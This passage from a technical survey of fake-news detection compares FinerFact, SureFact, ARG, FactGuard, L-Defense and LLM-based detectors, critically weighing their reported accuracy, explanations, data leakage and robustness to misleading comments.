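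It also has no examples of correct intermediate steps. The datasets label whole articles, and nobody marked which groups should indicate "fake", which posts were reliable or which words were important. Different combinations of group verdicts can therefore fit the labels equally well. In the invented example, suppose group 3 had given a probability of only 0.10 that the story was fake, while group 4 had an importance of 0.70 and the others 0.10 each. The final result would be 0.715, almost the same as before. Training would hardly distinguish between the two versions, although in one of them the model has misjudged the objection about the property.

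The comparisons are still useful. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that kernels can pick out the words that connect two pieces of evidence, which is a necessary part of the argument in the Clinton example. But the argument also depends on the order of events. If the post in group 3 had placed the deaths after the purchase instead of before it, "property" would still match "property" almost as well, but the point of the post would be reversed. BERT's numbers for the surrounding words may capture some of that difference. Researchers could test directly whether FinerFact uses it by changing "before" to "after" in such posts and checking whether the group's verdict changes, but Jin and colleagues' experiments don't include such a test.

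## FinerFact: results, explanations and the data it needs

Jin and colleagues tested FinerFact with five-fold cross-validation on 815 PolitiFact articles, 372 of them fake, and 7,612 GossipCop articles, 3,393 of them fake. FinerFact was more accurate than all eight detectors they compared it with. The table gives the accuracy of some of these detectors.

| Detector | Evidence besides the article | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
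|---|---|---|---|
| GRU-2 | None | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| GCAN | Social media data | 80.8% | 74.4% |
| KAN | Wikidata | 85.9% | 77.7% |
| FinerFact with KAN's type of text encoder | Posts and users | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| FinerFact | Posts and users | 90.9% | 83.2% |

GRU-2 is a neural network that processes words in order. GCAN, which Lu and Li published in 2020, uses attention to relate a story's text to data about how it spread.

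### The lead over KAN

The closest rival is *KAN* (Dun, Tu and colleagues, 2021). It finds the people, places and organisations that an article names and looks them up in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. For each one, it also collects the directly connected entries, which for Barack Obama include "politician" and "Democratic Party". Attention then gives more weight to the names that matter most to the article. This gives the classifier background on the names, but KAN doesn't check any of the article's claims. It uses no posts, so it can run at publication if its copy of Wikidata is no newer than the article.

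FinerFact led KAN by 5.1 points on PolitiFact and 5.5 on GossipCop. Some of that lead could come from BERT, because KAN processes text with a much smaller network that has no pre-training. To check, Jin and colleagues gave FinerFact the same type of network. Its accuracy fell by 2.3 points on PolitiFact, nearly half its lead, but by only 0.1 on GossipCop. The remaining lead amounts to about 23 articles on PolitiFact, which could be luck, and more than 400 on GossipCop, which is too many to be luck.

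That remaining lead could come from the posts, from the data about users or from the word-by-word comparison. Jin and colleagues removed five parts of FinerFact one at a time, and performance fell each time:

- the influence of saliency on a group's importance
- the channel that compares users
- the kernels, which they replaced with an ordinary graph network
- the importance weights, so that every group counted equally
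- the ranking of evidence, which they replaced with random selection

The kernel test is the most relevant to fine-grained reasoning, and it suggests that comparing individual words helps when there are posts to compare. All five versions use posts, so the experiments don't show whether this would also help a detector that has only the article.

The published results also warrant caution for two reasons. The results for seven of the eight rival detectors exactly match those in Dun and colleagues' paper, so Jin and colleagues evidently copied them instead of running those detectors again. The two teams may also have divided the articles differently.

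Some of FinerFact's figures are also inconsistent. Its F1 on PolitiFact is 0.9172, with a precision of 0.9196 and a recall of 0.9037. F1 can't exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall, which is 0.9117 here, even after averaging over folds. On GossipCop, the reported precision and recall would normally imply an accuracy of at least 85%, not 83.2%. Jin and colleagues may have averaged the measures in different ways. These discrepancies are too small to change the ranking, but score differences of a point or less mean little.

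### The missing baseline

Jin and colleagues list four of the rivals as content-based: GRU-2, a support vector machine (a standard classifier), a decision tree and a random forest. All four date from 2011 to 2016. None is a fine-tuned language model, although Jin and colleagues cite Pelrine and colleagues' study showing how strong such models are.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) supplied the missing comparison a few months later in *Reinforcement Subgraph Reasoning for Fake News Detection*, which introduced a new detector called SureFact. They used the same numbers of articles and ran FinerFact again alongside BERT and RoBERTa. Four of the researchers had also worked on FinerFact, so this wasn't an independent check.

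| Detector | What it uses | PolitiFact accuracy | PolitiFact AUROC | GossipCop accuracy | GossipCop AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Article | 83.3% | 0.863 | 81.2% | 0.837 |
| RoBERTa | Article | 88.4% | 0.918 | 81.5% | 0.862 |
| BERT | Posts | 86.2% | 0.913 | 84.8% | 0.853 |
| BERTweet | Posts | 87.8% | 0.916 | 84.8% | 0.862 |
| FinerFact | Article, posts, users | 90.9% | 0.930 | 83.7% | 0.864 |
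| SureFact | Article, posts, users | 94.4% | 0.941 | 86.6% | 0.880 |

RoBERTa, using only the article, scored higher than KAN's published results on both datasets. It trailed FinerFact by 2.5 points on PolitiFact, or about 20 articles, and by 2.2 points on GossipCop, where the two practically tied on AUROC. These gaps are much smaller than those in the original comparison. They are only a rough estimate of what FinerFact gains by waiting for readers to react, because FinerFact uses BERT and might do better with RoBERTa. When BERT used only the article, FinerFact led it by 7.6 points on PolitiFact and 2.5 on GossipCop.

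BERT also had higher accuracy than FinerFact on GossipCop when it labelled each post separately and took a majority vote, without using the article. FinerFact had the higher F1, but the re-run's F1 scores have the same inconsistencies as the original ones. One reason for FinerFact's weaker result may be that it is built to pick the best evidence from a large discussion, and celebrity stories attract little discussion. In Yang and colleagues' data, the average GossipCop article had a network of 47 claims, posts, users and keywords in total, compared with 205 for PolitiFact.

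### SureFact, the successor

SureFact keeps FinerFact's kernels but replaces its evidence selection, which relies on saliency formulas and a topic model that training can't improve. SureFact learns what to select through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different choices and receives a reward for good ones. It starts from the article, chooses eight of its claims or posts about it, and adds connected items to each, up to a limit of 64. The reward for a selection is the probability the classifier then assigns to the correct label.

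SureFact also accounts for how the items are connected. A post that reads "I doubt it" may count for or against a story, depending on which post it replies to. FinerFact compares the words of the two posts but does not directly record that one replies to the other.

SureFact still relies on the old saliency formulas, because it learns to imitate selections based on them before reinforcement learning begins. When Yang and colleagues skipped this stage, SureFact no longer beat its strongest rivals, although every other reduced version still did.

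Some of SureFact's lead may be unfair, because its description of each user includes how often that user took part in discussions of fake news. A discussion raises this count only when the article is fake, so if the count includes test articles, it partly reveals their labels. Yang and colleagues don't say that they counted only training articles.

### The Lisa Page story

FinerFact's other aim was to explain its verdicts. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a story that the website Your News Wire published on 17 July 2018. It claimed that Lisa Page, a former FBI lawyer, had told Congress that her superiors ordered her to hide that China, not Russia, had hacked the Democratic National Committee's server. The story drew largely on another website, which cited unnamed FBI sources. PolitiFact rated the headline "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating, in *No evidence that former FBI lawyer Lisa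 Page blamed the Chinese*. Page had testified behind closed doors, and her lawyer, who was present, said she had not mentioned Chinese hacking.

FinerFact labelled the story fake. Jin and colleagues show four of the topic groups behind this verdict. In group 1, readers who saw China as a threat believed the story. Group 2 included a comment doubting that the FBI would work with China. Readers in group 3 mostly criticised Hillary Clinton. Group 4 included a comment that a lawyer shouldn't have known about a server hack.

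The groups that leaned towards "true", 1 and 3, gave the story probabilities of 0.65 and 0.54 of being true, and FinerFact assigned them an importance of about 0.15 and 0.16. The two doubting groups gave it probabilities of 0.18 and 0.29, with an importance of about 0.27 and 0.23. The four contribute

0.35 × 0.15 + 0.46 × 0.16 + 0.82 × 0.27 + 0.71 × 0.23 ≈ 0.51

to the probability that the story is fake. Their importances add up to only 0.81, so a fifth group, which Jin and colleagues don't show, presumably holds the other 0.19. Depending on that group, the final probability lies between 0.51 and 0.70. FinerFact was right, but not by much.

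Jin and colleagues also report which words received the most attention. When FinerFact compared group 2 with group 4, the top word in group 2 was "conspiracy". FinerFact only identified the word as a connection between the two groups, and the researchers took this as a sign that people who like conspiracy theories made the story up. But the post with that word begins "Trump is always 10 steps ahead of everything" and adds that he has often talked about such a conspiracy. The post reads more like support for the story than doubt about it.

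The attention given to users is easier to interpret. When FinerFact compared group 4 with group 1, it gave the most weight to a user who had replied to people in group 1 with a relevant objection, that stealing intellectual property is different from hacking a server.

Still, none of these readers knew what Page had said in a closed hearing, so their posts could show only that the story was implausible. Showing that it was false required access to the testimony.

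### Whether attention explains a verdict

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. If "conspiracy" and "hacked" could swap weights without changing the verdict, calling either word the reason for the verdict would be misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong, and that whether attention weights explain a model depends on what people want from an explanation.

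FinerFact's group importances are better supported as explanations than its word weights. The final probability is a weighted sum of the groups' verdicts, so readers can calculate what each group contributed. But each verdict includes information from the other groups, so the posts in group 4 may have influenced the result through group 1. A direct test would delete the words or posts with the highest weights and check whether the verdict changes more than when random ones are deleted. Jin and colleagues don't report such a test.

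The researchers acknowledge that the main limitation of their work is the difficulty of evaluating interpretability, because there are no correct explanations to compare FinerFact's with. They asked five people to rate its topics after looking at the keywords and claims, and 51 of 60 topics scored at least 3 on a four-point scale. This suggests that most topics made sense to people, but the ratings don't test the explanation of any verdict.

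Yang and colleagues tested the explanations more directly. They gave six people evidence about 30 PolitiFact articles, half of them fake, and two minutes to judge each article. The evidence took one of three forms: FinerFact's list of 30 posts and 30 users, a drawing of the whole network, or five small networks that SureFact selected. Their reported percentages correspond to 44 correct judgements out of 60 with FinerFact's list, 46 with the whole network and 49 with SureFact's selection.

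FinerFact's selection therefore helped people no more than the unfiltered network did. FinerFact was right about 91% of PolitiFact articles, while people using its evidence were right 73% of the time. The model may have relied on patterns that the list doesn't convey, or people may have needed more time. With only 60 judgements per format, the ranking is uncertain, although Yang and colleagues report that SureFact's advantage was statistically significant. Their experiment also measures whether the evidence helps people reach the right answer, not whether it shows how the model reached its own.

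Later systems often have a large language model write out its reasons. In *RoE-FND* (2026), for example, one model gives each of two written arguments with opposite conclusions a score from 0 to 10. People can follow a written argument more easily than a table of weights, but it too may differ from what determined the verdict.

### Using FinerFact early

FinerFact can't run until people have posted about an article. Jin and colleagues don't report any test limited to the first hours of discussion, so it is unclear how soon FinerFact becomes useful.

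For such a test to be fair, researchers would need to remove the later posts and also use the retweet and follower counts a platform would have had at the time. These counts normally date from the day researchers downloaded them, so a post from the first ten minutes could rank highly because of retweets it received a week later.

Late posts can also contain the verdict that the detector is meant to predict. Jin and colleagues deleted hashtags, user names and web addresses from the posts, but this would leave a sentence such as "PolitiFact says this is false". A detector that uses this sentence is relying on the verdict of the organisation that supplied the label.

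Dividing the articles at random may help FinerFact in another way. Kim and colleagues found that most users who regularly share news share almost entirely fake stories or almost entirely real ones. This tendency was strongest in the first 30 minutes for PolitiFact and the first 5 minutes for GossipCop. FinerFact describes users by their numbers of followers, friends, lists and posts, and this combination could be enough to identify an account. FinerFact might then recognise an account from the training articles and assume that it is sharing the same kind of news again. A platform could legitimately use an account's history, but only the part that came before the new article. Kim and colleagues measured a loss of up to 8.6 points when they respected the order of events, but they tested other social detectors, so the size of the loss for FinerFact is unknown.

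### Malicious comments

A story's promoters can join the discussion about it. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding misleading comments while leaving the article unchanged. Three language models wrote comments that distorted facts, confused the logic or manipulated emotions. The table shows F1 scores on two Chinese datasets before and after the attack.

| Detector | Weibo16 | Weibo20 |
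|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 90.2 → 72.7 | 88.4 → 55.7 |
| GenFEND | 91.5 → 57.8 | 89.2 → 64.0 |
| Dual-CAN | 89.5 → 36.6 | 87.2 → 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model | 83.1 → 28.2 | 82.3 → 36.7 |

The test sets are small, with 182 and 296 stories, but the losses are far too large to be due to chance. Emotional comments reversed the most correct verdicts, about 28% on average, compared with 24% for confused logic and 21% for distorted facts.

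Tong and colleagues didn't test FinerFact. Its ranking should give it some protection, because FinerFact is unlikely to select a comment from a new account without followers or retweets. But an attacker can learn from the same ranking what to fake. Raising a post from 9 to 99 retweets doubles its starting score, and a few accounts can add one another to lists. An attacker who controls a few popular accounts could therefore do more damage than one who posts hundreds of ignored comments.

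*CogniDir* defends a detector by training it on malicious comments. After each round, the program checks which of the three types the detector handles worst and includes more of that type in the next round. This training raised the detector's score from 79.2 to 94.5 on the attacked Weibo16 stories and from 72.8 to 94.7 on Weibo20.

The Weibo20 result is suspiciously good, because the same detector scored only 93.6 with the original comments, and misleading comments should not make a story easier to judge. Every comment in this attack pushes towards the wrong answer, so a detector that learns to recognise such comments can predict the opposite of what they suggest. Real discussions mix honest and dishonest comments, and doing the same there could lead a detector to reject a correct warning. The test attacks also came from the same three language models as the training attacks. Tong and colleagues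 acknowledge that they have not thoroughly tested comments from other models, and that generated comments can't fully represent those written by real people.

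## Adding a large language model's reasoning to a small detector

FinerFact relies on readers' posts for its reasons. A large language model can write reasons from the article alone, so a detector that uses them can run as soon as the article is published. In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) began by testing whether GPT-3.5 could replace small detectors. It could not, but its written reasons (*rationales*) were useful to a small detector.

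### GPT-3.5 against a fine-tuned BERT

Hu and colleagues used Weibo21 and GossipCop, removed duplicates and split both datasets by date. The test sets held 1,951 Chinese items, 814 of them fake, and 1,258 English articles, 234 of them fake. GPT-3.5 received only the text and one of four kinds of prompt. A *zero-shot* prompt describes the task and gives no examples. A *few-shot* prompt adds four labelled examples, two real and two fake. The other two are *chain-of-thought* versions of these, which get the model to reason before it answers. The zero-shot version adds a sentence such as "Let's think step by step", and the few-shot version includes a sample rationale with each example.

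| Model | Macro-F1, Weibo21 | Macro-F1, GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 67.6 | 56.8 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot chain of thought | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 72.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot chain of thought | 68.1 | 70.2 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 75.3 | 76.5 |

BERT outperformed GPT-3.5 on both datasets, although it processed at most 170 tokens of each article. With its best prompt, GPT-3.5 correctly classified 81.3% of the GossipCop articles, the same accuracy as labeling every article real.

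BERT had a large advantage because it had trained on 5,204 Chinese items and 3,884 English ones. On GossipCop, some of what it learned may be a shortcut, such as recognizing the house style of E! Online, which a model can't learn without seeing examples. Giving GPT-3.5 four examples raised its GossipCop score by 13 points, so part of its problem was probably unfamiliarity with the dataset.

Hu and colleagues then sorted the rationales for 500 items from each dataset by type of argument. Most were based on the wording or on common sense. GPT-3.5 pointed to the urgent, panicky tone of a fake warning that nearly all of the year's cherries had maggots. It wrote that the situation in another fake story, about a local official with nine properties and six wives, was almost impossible.

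GPT-3.5 tried to check facts from memory in only 17% of its Chinese rationales and 24% of its English ones. Its verdicts scored lowest in these cases, with a macro-F1 of about 63 in both languages. For example, one fake item reported that a party congress had lowered the marriage age to 18. GPT-3.5 replied that Chinese law already allowed marriage at 18 and classified the story as real.

The rationales are useful only if a program can tell the good ones from the bad. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote between BERT and two GPT-3.5 verdicts, one based on wording and one on common sense. The vote scored 73.5 on Weibo21 and 72.4 on GossipCop, worse than BERT alone. An "oracle" that always picked a correct verdict when there was one would have scored 90.8 and 87.8, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of how much a better combination could gain. But these scores are less impressive than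 they look, because an oracle choosing among three coin tosses would score about 87 and 82.

### How ARG uses the rationales

The adaptive rationale guidance network (ARG) is a detector that learns which rationales to use. For every article, GPT-3.5 writes one rationale about the wording and another about common sense, each with a verdict. Asked directly about a fake story on leaked photographs of the athlete Liu Xiang's tendon surgery, GPT-3.5 classified it as real. But it wrote in its common-sense rationale that pictures of a real operation don't usually leak, and in its wording rationale that the language was emotional.

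One BERT model turns the article into numbers, and another does the same for the rationales. ARG then applies attention in both directions between the article and each rationale. For each word of a rationale, it forms a weighted sum of the words of the article. Averaging these sums over the rationale gives a "guided" description of the article that emphasises what the rationale discusses. In the surgery story, it might emphasise "photos" and "exposed". Attention in the opposite direction gives a description of the rationale that emphasises what is relevant to the article.

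Two extra training tasks help ARG interpret the rationales. In one, it predicts from the rationale's text whether GPT-3.5 classified the article as real or fake. In the other, it predicts whether that verdict was correct, which Hu and colleagues use as the measure of a rationale's usefulness. During training, the verdict can be checked against the article's true label. For a new article, ARG estimates usefulness from learned patterns, such as that an appeal to common sense tends to be right about miracle cures.

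A small network also gives each rationale a weight, w, based on the same description that ARG uses to estimate usefulness. The final description of the article is

c(1) × article + c(2) × w(wording) × guided by wording + c(3) × w(common sense) × guided by common sense.

After training, the three values of c are fixed, while each w varies by article. A classifier turns the result into a verdict.

According to these formulas, a rationale affects how much each part of the article counts in the final description, but contributes none of its own words. An outside fact in a GPT-3.5 rationale can therefore affect ARG's verdict only by changing those weights.

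Querying a large language model about every article is expensive, so Hu and colleagues also built ARG-D, which needs only the article. They used *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". ARG-D starts with ARG's article encoder and classifier, and an added module learns to produce numbers close to ARG's final description without rationales.

### What the rationales add

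ARG reached a macro-F1 of 78.4 on Weibo21 and 79.0 on GossipCop, 3.1 and 2.5 points more than BERT. It got about 62 more verdicts right on the Chinese test set and 20 more on the English one. Simply joining the numbers representing the rationales to those representing the article gave 76.7 and 77.7. Without its two extra training tasks, ARG scored 76.9 and 78.0, barely better than simple joining, so the exchange of attention adds little on its own.

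ARG's improvement over BERT seems to come from GPT-3.5's advice. Of the articles that ARG got right and BERT got wrong, GPT-3.5 had judged about 80% correctly from at least one perspective. Across all of BERT's mistakes, a rough calculation from the oracle scores puts that share at only half to two-thirds.

ARG-D scored 77.1 and 77.8, so it kept more than half of the gain without any reasoning about the new article. Most of the benefit apparently comes from what the detector learns from the rationales during training. Hu and colleagues also describe a compromise in which ARG-D classifies every item and ARG then reclassifies the 23% with the least confident predictions. This combination matched the 78.4 that ARG scored on its own.

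ARG did less well in tests by Guo and colleagues, who ran it with background texts from GPT-4o instead of rationales. Its accuracy was 85.6% on the original PolitiFact articles, three points below SheepDog's, and between 69% and 74% after emotional rewriting. The comparison puts ARG at a disadvantage, because its extra training tasks use the verdict in a rationale, and a background text contains no verdict.

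### FactGuard and other successors

*FactGuard* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps ARG's common-sense rationales but replaces the comments on wording with a summary of the article's topic and main events. A language model extracts these in plain terms to reduce the influence of style. The detector then uses attention to compare the summary with the rationale.

ARG learns to predict when GPT-3.5 is right, whereas FactGuard gives the language model's advice more weight when the model has labelled the article fake. Training pushes one weight on the advice towards 0 and a second weight towards 1 when the model has given that label. This makes sense for text-only detection, because a well-made fake may contain nothing the model would flag as implausible, so a verdict of "real" is weak evidence.

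Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Truth Becomes Clearer Through Debate!*, have several language-model agents debate the article. A trained model represents the debate as a graph and uses attention to weigh the arguments. Their system, TED, and FactGuard both use ARG's datasets, so the scores are comparable:

| Detector | Large model needed for each article? | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
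| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | Yes | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| BERT | No | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| ARG-D | No | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| ARG | Yes | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| FactGuard-D (distilled) | No | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| TED | Yes | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| FactGuard | Yes | 80.1 | 80.5 |

FactGuard correctly classifies about 12 more articles than TED on Weibo21, and the two have the same accuracy on GossipCop. He et al. ran their experiments with a single random seed and took TED's scores from the earlier paper, so the order of the top two is uncertain. FactGuard-D's result is more useful in practice because the model equals or beats the full ARG and needs only the article as input.

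FactGuard also tests the inputs separately, which shows how much of the evidence is in the original wording. On GossipCop, a detector given only the summary scored 76.9, about the same as one given only the original article (76.5). On Weibo21, the summary alone scored 69.0, compared with 76.8 for the article. The gap on Weibo21 may mean that the summary lost telling details or that the original wording contains a shortcut. FactGuard keeps the original text as an input, so it can still use whatever the summary leaves out, including style.

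Other detectors with distilled reasoning have scored much higher under easier conditions. *LLM-MRD* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can process images, to write separate analyses of an item's text, its picture and whether the two match. A small detector learned to imitate numerical versions of these analyses and reached 95.9% accuracy on Weibo21, where FactGuard reached 80.4%. But EANN, an older detector, scored 87.0% in the LLM-MRD comparison and only 75.6% in Hu and colleagues' test, which used a text-only version of EANN and split the data by date. Much of the difference between LLM-MRD and FactGuard therefore comes from how they were tested and from LLM-MRD's use of pictures.

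### L-Defense: arguing both sides

A detector can also ask a language model to argue for both possible verdicts and compare the arguments. L-Defense, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, proposed, does this for short claims. It works in three stages:

1. A RoBERTa model splits the news reports about a claim into sentences. It scores how strongly each sentence suggests that the claim is true and how strongly it suggests that the claim is false, and selects ten sentences for each side.
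2. A language model receives the claim, the label "true" and the ten supporting sentences, and explains why the claim is true. It then does the same for "false" with the other ten.
3. A larger RoBERTa model compares the two explanations and gives the verdict. L-Defense shows the user the explanation that matches it.

Wang and colleagues assume that the argument for the correct side will usually be more informative and better supported, even when most reports repeat the false version. They designed the method to avoid simply following the majority.

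L-Defense uses reports found by keyword search as well as the claim itself, so it is not a text-only detector. Wang and colleagues exclude fact-checkers' written reasons, but some of the reports are reactions to the claim and could only have been written after it. For example, one claim blamed Barack Obama's administration for the shortage of N95 masks in early 2020. As evidence for the "false" side, L-Defense selected passages accusing Donald Trump of shifting the blame to a president who had left office more than three years earlier.

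The result depends heavily on the reports. On RAWFC, a set of claims from the fact-checking site Snopes labeled true, half true or false, the LLaMA2 version scored a macro-F1 of 60.1. When the language model wrote its explanations without the reports, the score fell to 52.5. FactLLaMA, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the claims alone, scored 53.8. The test set has only 200 claims, so the last two scores are about equal. Without the reports, arguing both sides has no clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

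*Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. Llama 3 writes one argument for a news item's label and one against it. Two BERT encoders then learn how well each argument fits the news. The method depends on language models easily producing plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

### Newer models judging the article alone

GPT-3.5 is an old model, so its loss to BERT doesn't establish how current models would do. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, did no better on the same test. Two studies from 2026 cover more recent models.

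Lai's study of entertainment news tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on the text of GossipCop articles, without any examples or outside evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged 17.5% of 1,421 genuine entertainment stories as fake, but only 7.4% of genuine hard news. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude and Gemini wrongly flagged very few stories of either kind, which could mean that they are accurate or that they seldom answer "fake".

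In 56 of the 85 false alarms that Lai examined, the model had treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify, treated entertainment journalism in general as unreliable, or both. A reader with only the text can't verify such a story either, so the right answer is "unknown", but the prompt didn't allow that answer.

Lai also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 347 fake entertainment stories, and it caught only 51% of them. With the mix of fake and real articles in Hu and colleagues' test set, these error rates would give a macro-F1 of about 65, well below BERT's 76.5. Telling the model it was a fact-checker for entertainment news corrected 77 of its 155 false alarms without lowering the share of fakes it caught. The same instruction corrected only 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 false alarms.

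Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, compared large models with much smaller ones they had fine-tuned to write a rationale before the verdict. They collected about 316,000 fact-checked claims, had three Qwen3 models write rationales for them, and trained on 200,000 of the best. None of the models in the table could search for evidence. The first row shows the score for always answering "real".

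| Model | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "real" | 50.0% | 66.7% | 73.9% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.1% | 57.1% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.7% | 82.5% | 85.2% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 87.0% | 86.6% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.2% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 78.9% |
| LonsRex-4B (fine-tuned) | 68.0% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 85.0% |

The most surprising result came from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open *reasoning model*, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On three of the four datasets, it did worse than a program that never flags anything. Wang, Miao and colleagues attribute this to "over-verification", in which a reasoning model checks more points than an ordinary one and tends to answer "fake" if any of them looks wrong. If each check had a 5% chance of raising a false objection, a true story would have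 a 23% chance of at least one objection after five checks and a 54% chance after fifteen.

Long reasoning may still work well when the model has evidence. In *LiveFact*, which supplies dated evidence, gpt-oss-120b was among the most accurate models, with about 80% of its labels correct on the day of the headline. When it has only the text, it cannot answer many of its own checks, and it apparently counts the missing answers against the story.

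Researchers have also begun to train detectors by reinforcement learning. *DeLIVeR* (2026) has a language model write several sets of questions about a claim, scores each set partly by whether it leads to the correct verdict, and trains the model to favour sets that score above the group's average. But the questions are used to query a knowledge graph, so the model learns to search for evidence rather than to judge the claim from its text alone.

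Whether small models still beat large ones depends on the kind of news. On GossipCop, the 2024 ranking holds for every large model with enough published figures to compare, though part of BERT's lead may come from shortcuts in the dataset. The ranking was never secure on political news. Lai cites a 2023 study by Pelrine and colleagues in which GPT-4 beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa on two other datasets without any training on them, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89% on PolitiFact++, slightly ahead of LonsRex-4B. LonsRex-4B has about 4 billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as BERT, so its success is better evidence for training on labelled news than for using a small model. Newer models may also do better.

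### Do the rationales drive the verdict?

A rationale can be convincing without being the reason for the verdict. L-Defense chooses which explanation to show only after reaching its verdict. The explanations do influence the verdict, since the score fell from 60.1 to 51.8 when Wang and colleagues gave the final model the selected sentences instead. But a user who finds the chosen explanation persuasive should remember that the language model also generated one for the opposite verdict.

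In ARG, GPT-3.5's rationale for the article being judged has a small effect. ARG-D, which doesn't use the rationale, scores only 1.3 points lower on Weibo21 and 1.2 points lower on GossipCop. Showing users the rationale as the explanation for ARG's verdict would therefore often mislead them, especially when that verdict differs from GPT-3.5's.

Wang, Miao and colleagues measured the effect of individual steps within a rationale. They deleted one step at a time and recorded how much a language model's confidence in the verdict changed:

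contribution of a step = ln P(verdict | claim, full rationale) − ln P(verdict | claim, rationale without the step)

If deleting a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, its contribution is 0.41. If deleting it instead raises the probability to 0.92, its contribution is −0.02, and the step was slightly unhelpful.

Most steps had a contribution close to zero, even in rationales that led to the correct verdict, and about 43% had a negative contribution. Two steps were enough to keep the model almost as confident in only 2.8% of the correct rationales, and four or fewer were enough in 12.9%. For gpt-oss-120b, nearly half of the rationales consisted almost entirely of steps that didn't help.

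These results suggest that much of a typical rationale has little effect on the verdict, but the method probably exaggerates this. If two steps make the same point, deleting either one changes nothing, even though the point may be decisive. Random variation around zero would also produce small negative contributions. The test measures how a model responds to a finished rationale, which may come from a different model. It doesn't show what determined the verdict when the rationale was being written.

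Training on rationales still seems to help. When Wang, Miao and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on labels alone, it scored 40.5% accuracy on PolitiFact++, while LonsRex-4B reached 87.1%. The label-only score is too low to be a fair baseline, since always answering "real" would give 66.7% and fine-tuned classifiers usually learn well from labels. Training on all 598,000 rationales that led to the correct label is a better comparison, and it gave 77.6%. Removing rationales full of useless steps improved the detector even though it left only a third of the data.

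Repeating a question is another simple check. Lai reran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 249 entertainment stories it had wrongly flagged, with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero. The model changed its verdict on 94. It gave a one-sentence reason with each answer, but a reason can't fully explain a verdict if the same text and prompt can also produce a different one.

*MisSpans* (2026) sets a stricter task, in which models must mark the exact false passages in a fake story. A model that relies on tone can correctly label a story as fake, but it would have trouble finding the false passages.

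### Reasoning or recalling the answer

Hu and colleagues split their data by date, which keeps BERT from training on later articles, but GPT-3.5's training data may still include reports of how a story turned out. He and colleagues list this kind of contamination as future work. The rationale may not reveal it, because a model trained on reports that a story was a hoax can still generate a rationale that cites implausible details and sensational language.

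One way to test whether a model is recalling debunkings is to use news from after its training. On *RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark, GPT-4o judged 70.1% of the items from before 2024 correctly, but only 48.7% of those from 2025. Recall explains at most part of this drop, because the model also lacked ordinary background for the newer items, such as who held an office, and those items may have been harder.

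*Debate-to-Detect* (2025) reports better results on 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ends, which the paper says was in June 2024. Asked directly, GPT-4o labelled 74.5% correctly, compared with 57.4% for always answering "real". A structured debate between copies of the model raised this to 83.9%. The researchers checked by hand and found none of the 254 fakes word for word in earlier public sources. Rumours can return in new wording, so GPT-4o could have known older versions of some of them. Even so, the result is good evidence that a language model can recognise many new fakes without remembering a specific debunking.

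Researchers could also apply Lu and Setiawan's name-blanking test to ARG. They would have GPT-3.5 write its rationales from articles with the names removed, then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss for a model trained before the events.

ARG-D, the distilled detector, never sends a new article to GPT-3.5, so it can't benefit from GPT-3.5's recall of how that story turned out. Its gains over BERT, 1.8 points on Weibo21 and 1.3 on GossipCop, must come from what it learned on older articles. ARG does consult GPT-3.5 about each new article, and gains another 1.3 points on Weibo21 and 1.2 on GossipCop. Recall of the test stories could explain at most those additional points.

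## Checking an article claim by claim against evidence

A claim-by-claim checker searches outside documents for facts that are in neither the article nor the language model's memory. A rationale written from the article alone can't supply those facts. The checker needs no posts, users or other propagation data, but it isn't a text-only detector because it relies on outside documents. Whether it can work when the article is published depends on what others have already written about the subject.

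### HiSS: one claim, step by step

Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, noticed that GPT-3.5, under ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, skipped parts of a claim and made up facts when it lacked information. Their remedy, hierarchical step-by-step prompting (HiSS), needs no training. The prompt gives GPT-3.5 four worked examples to imitate, followed by the claim to check.

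One test claim is that 57% of US federal spending goes to the military and just 1% to food and agriculture, including food stamps. The correct label is "false". GPT-3.5 first splits the claim into two subclaims, one for each percentage. The model determines how many subclaims to write, and one example in the prompt shows a simple claim left whole.

For the first subclaim, GPT-3.5 generates the question "What percentage of federal spending goes to the military?" The program then stops it and prompts it to state whether it is confident that it can answer. It outputs "yes" and answers from memory that about one-sixth, or roughly 17%, goes to national defence, so the first subclaim is wrong.

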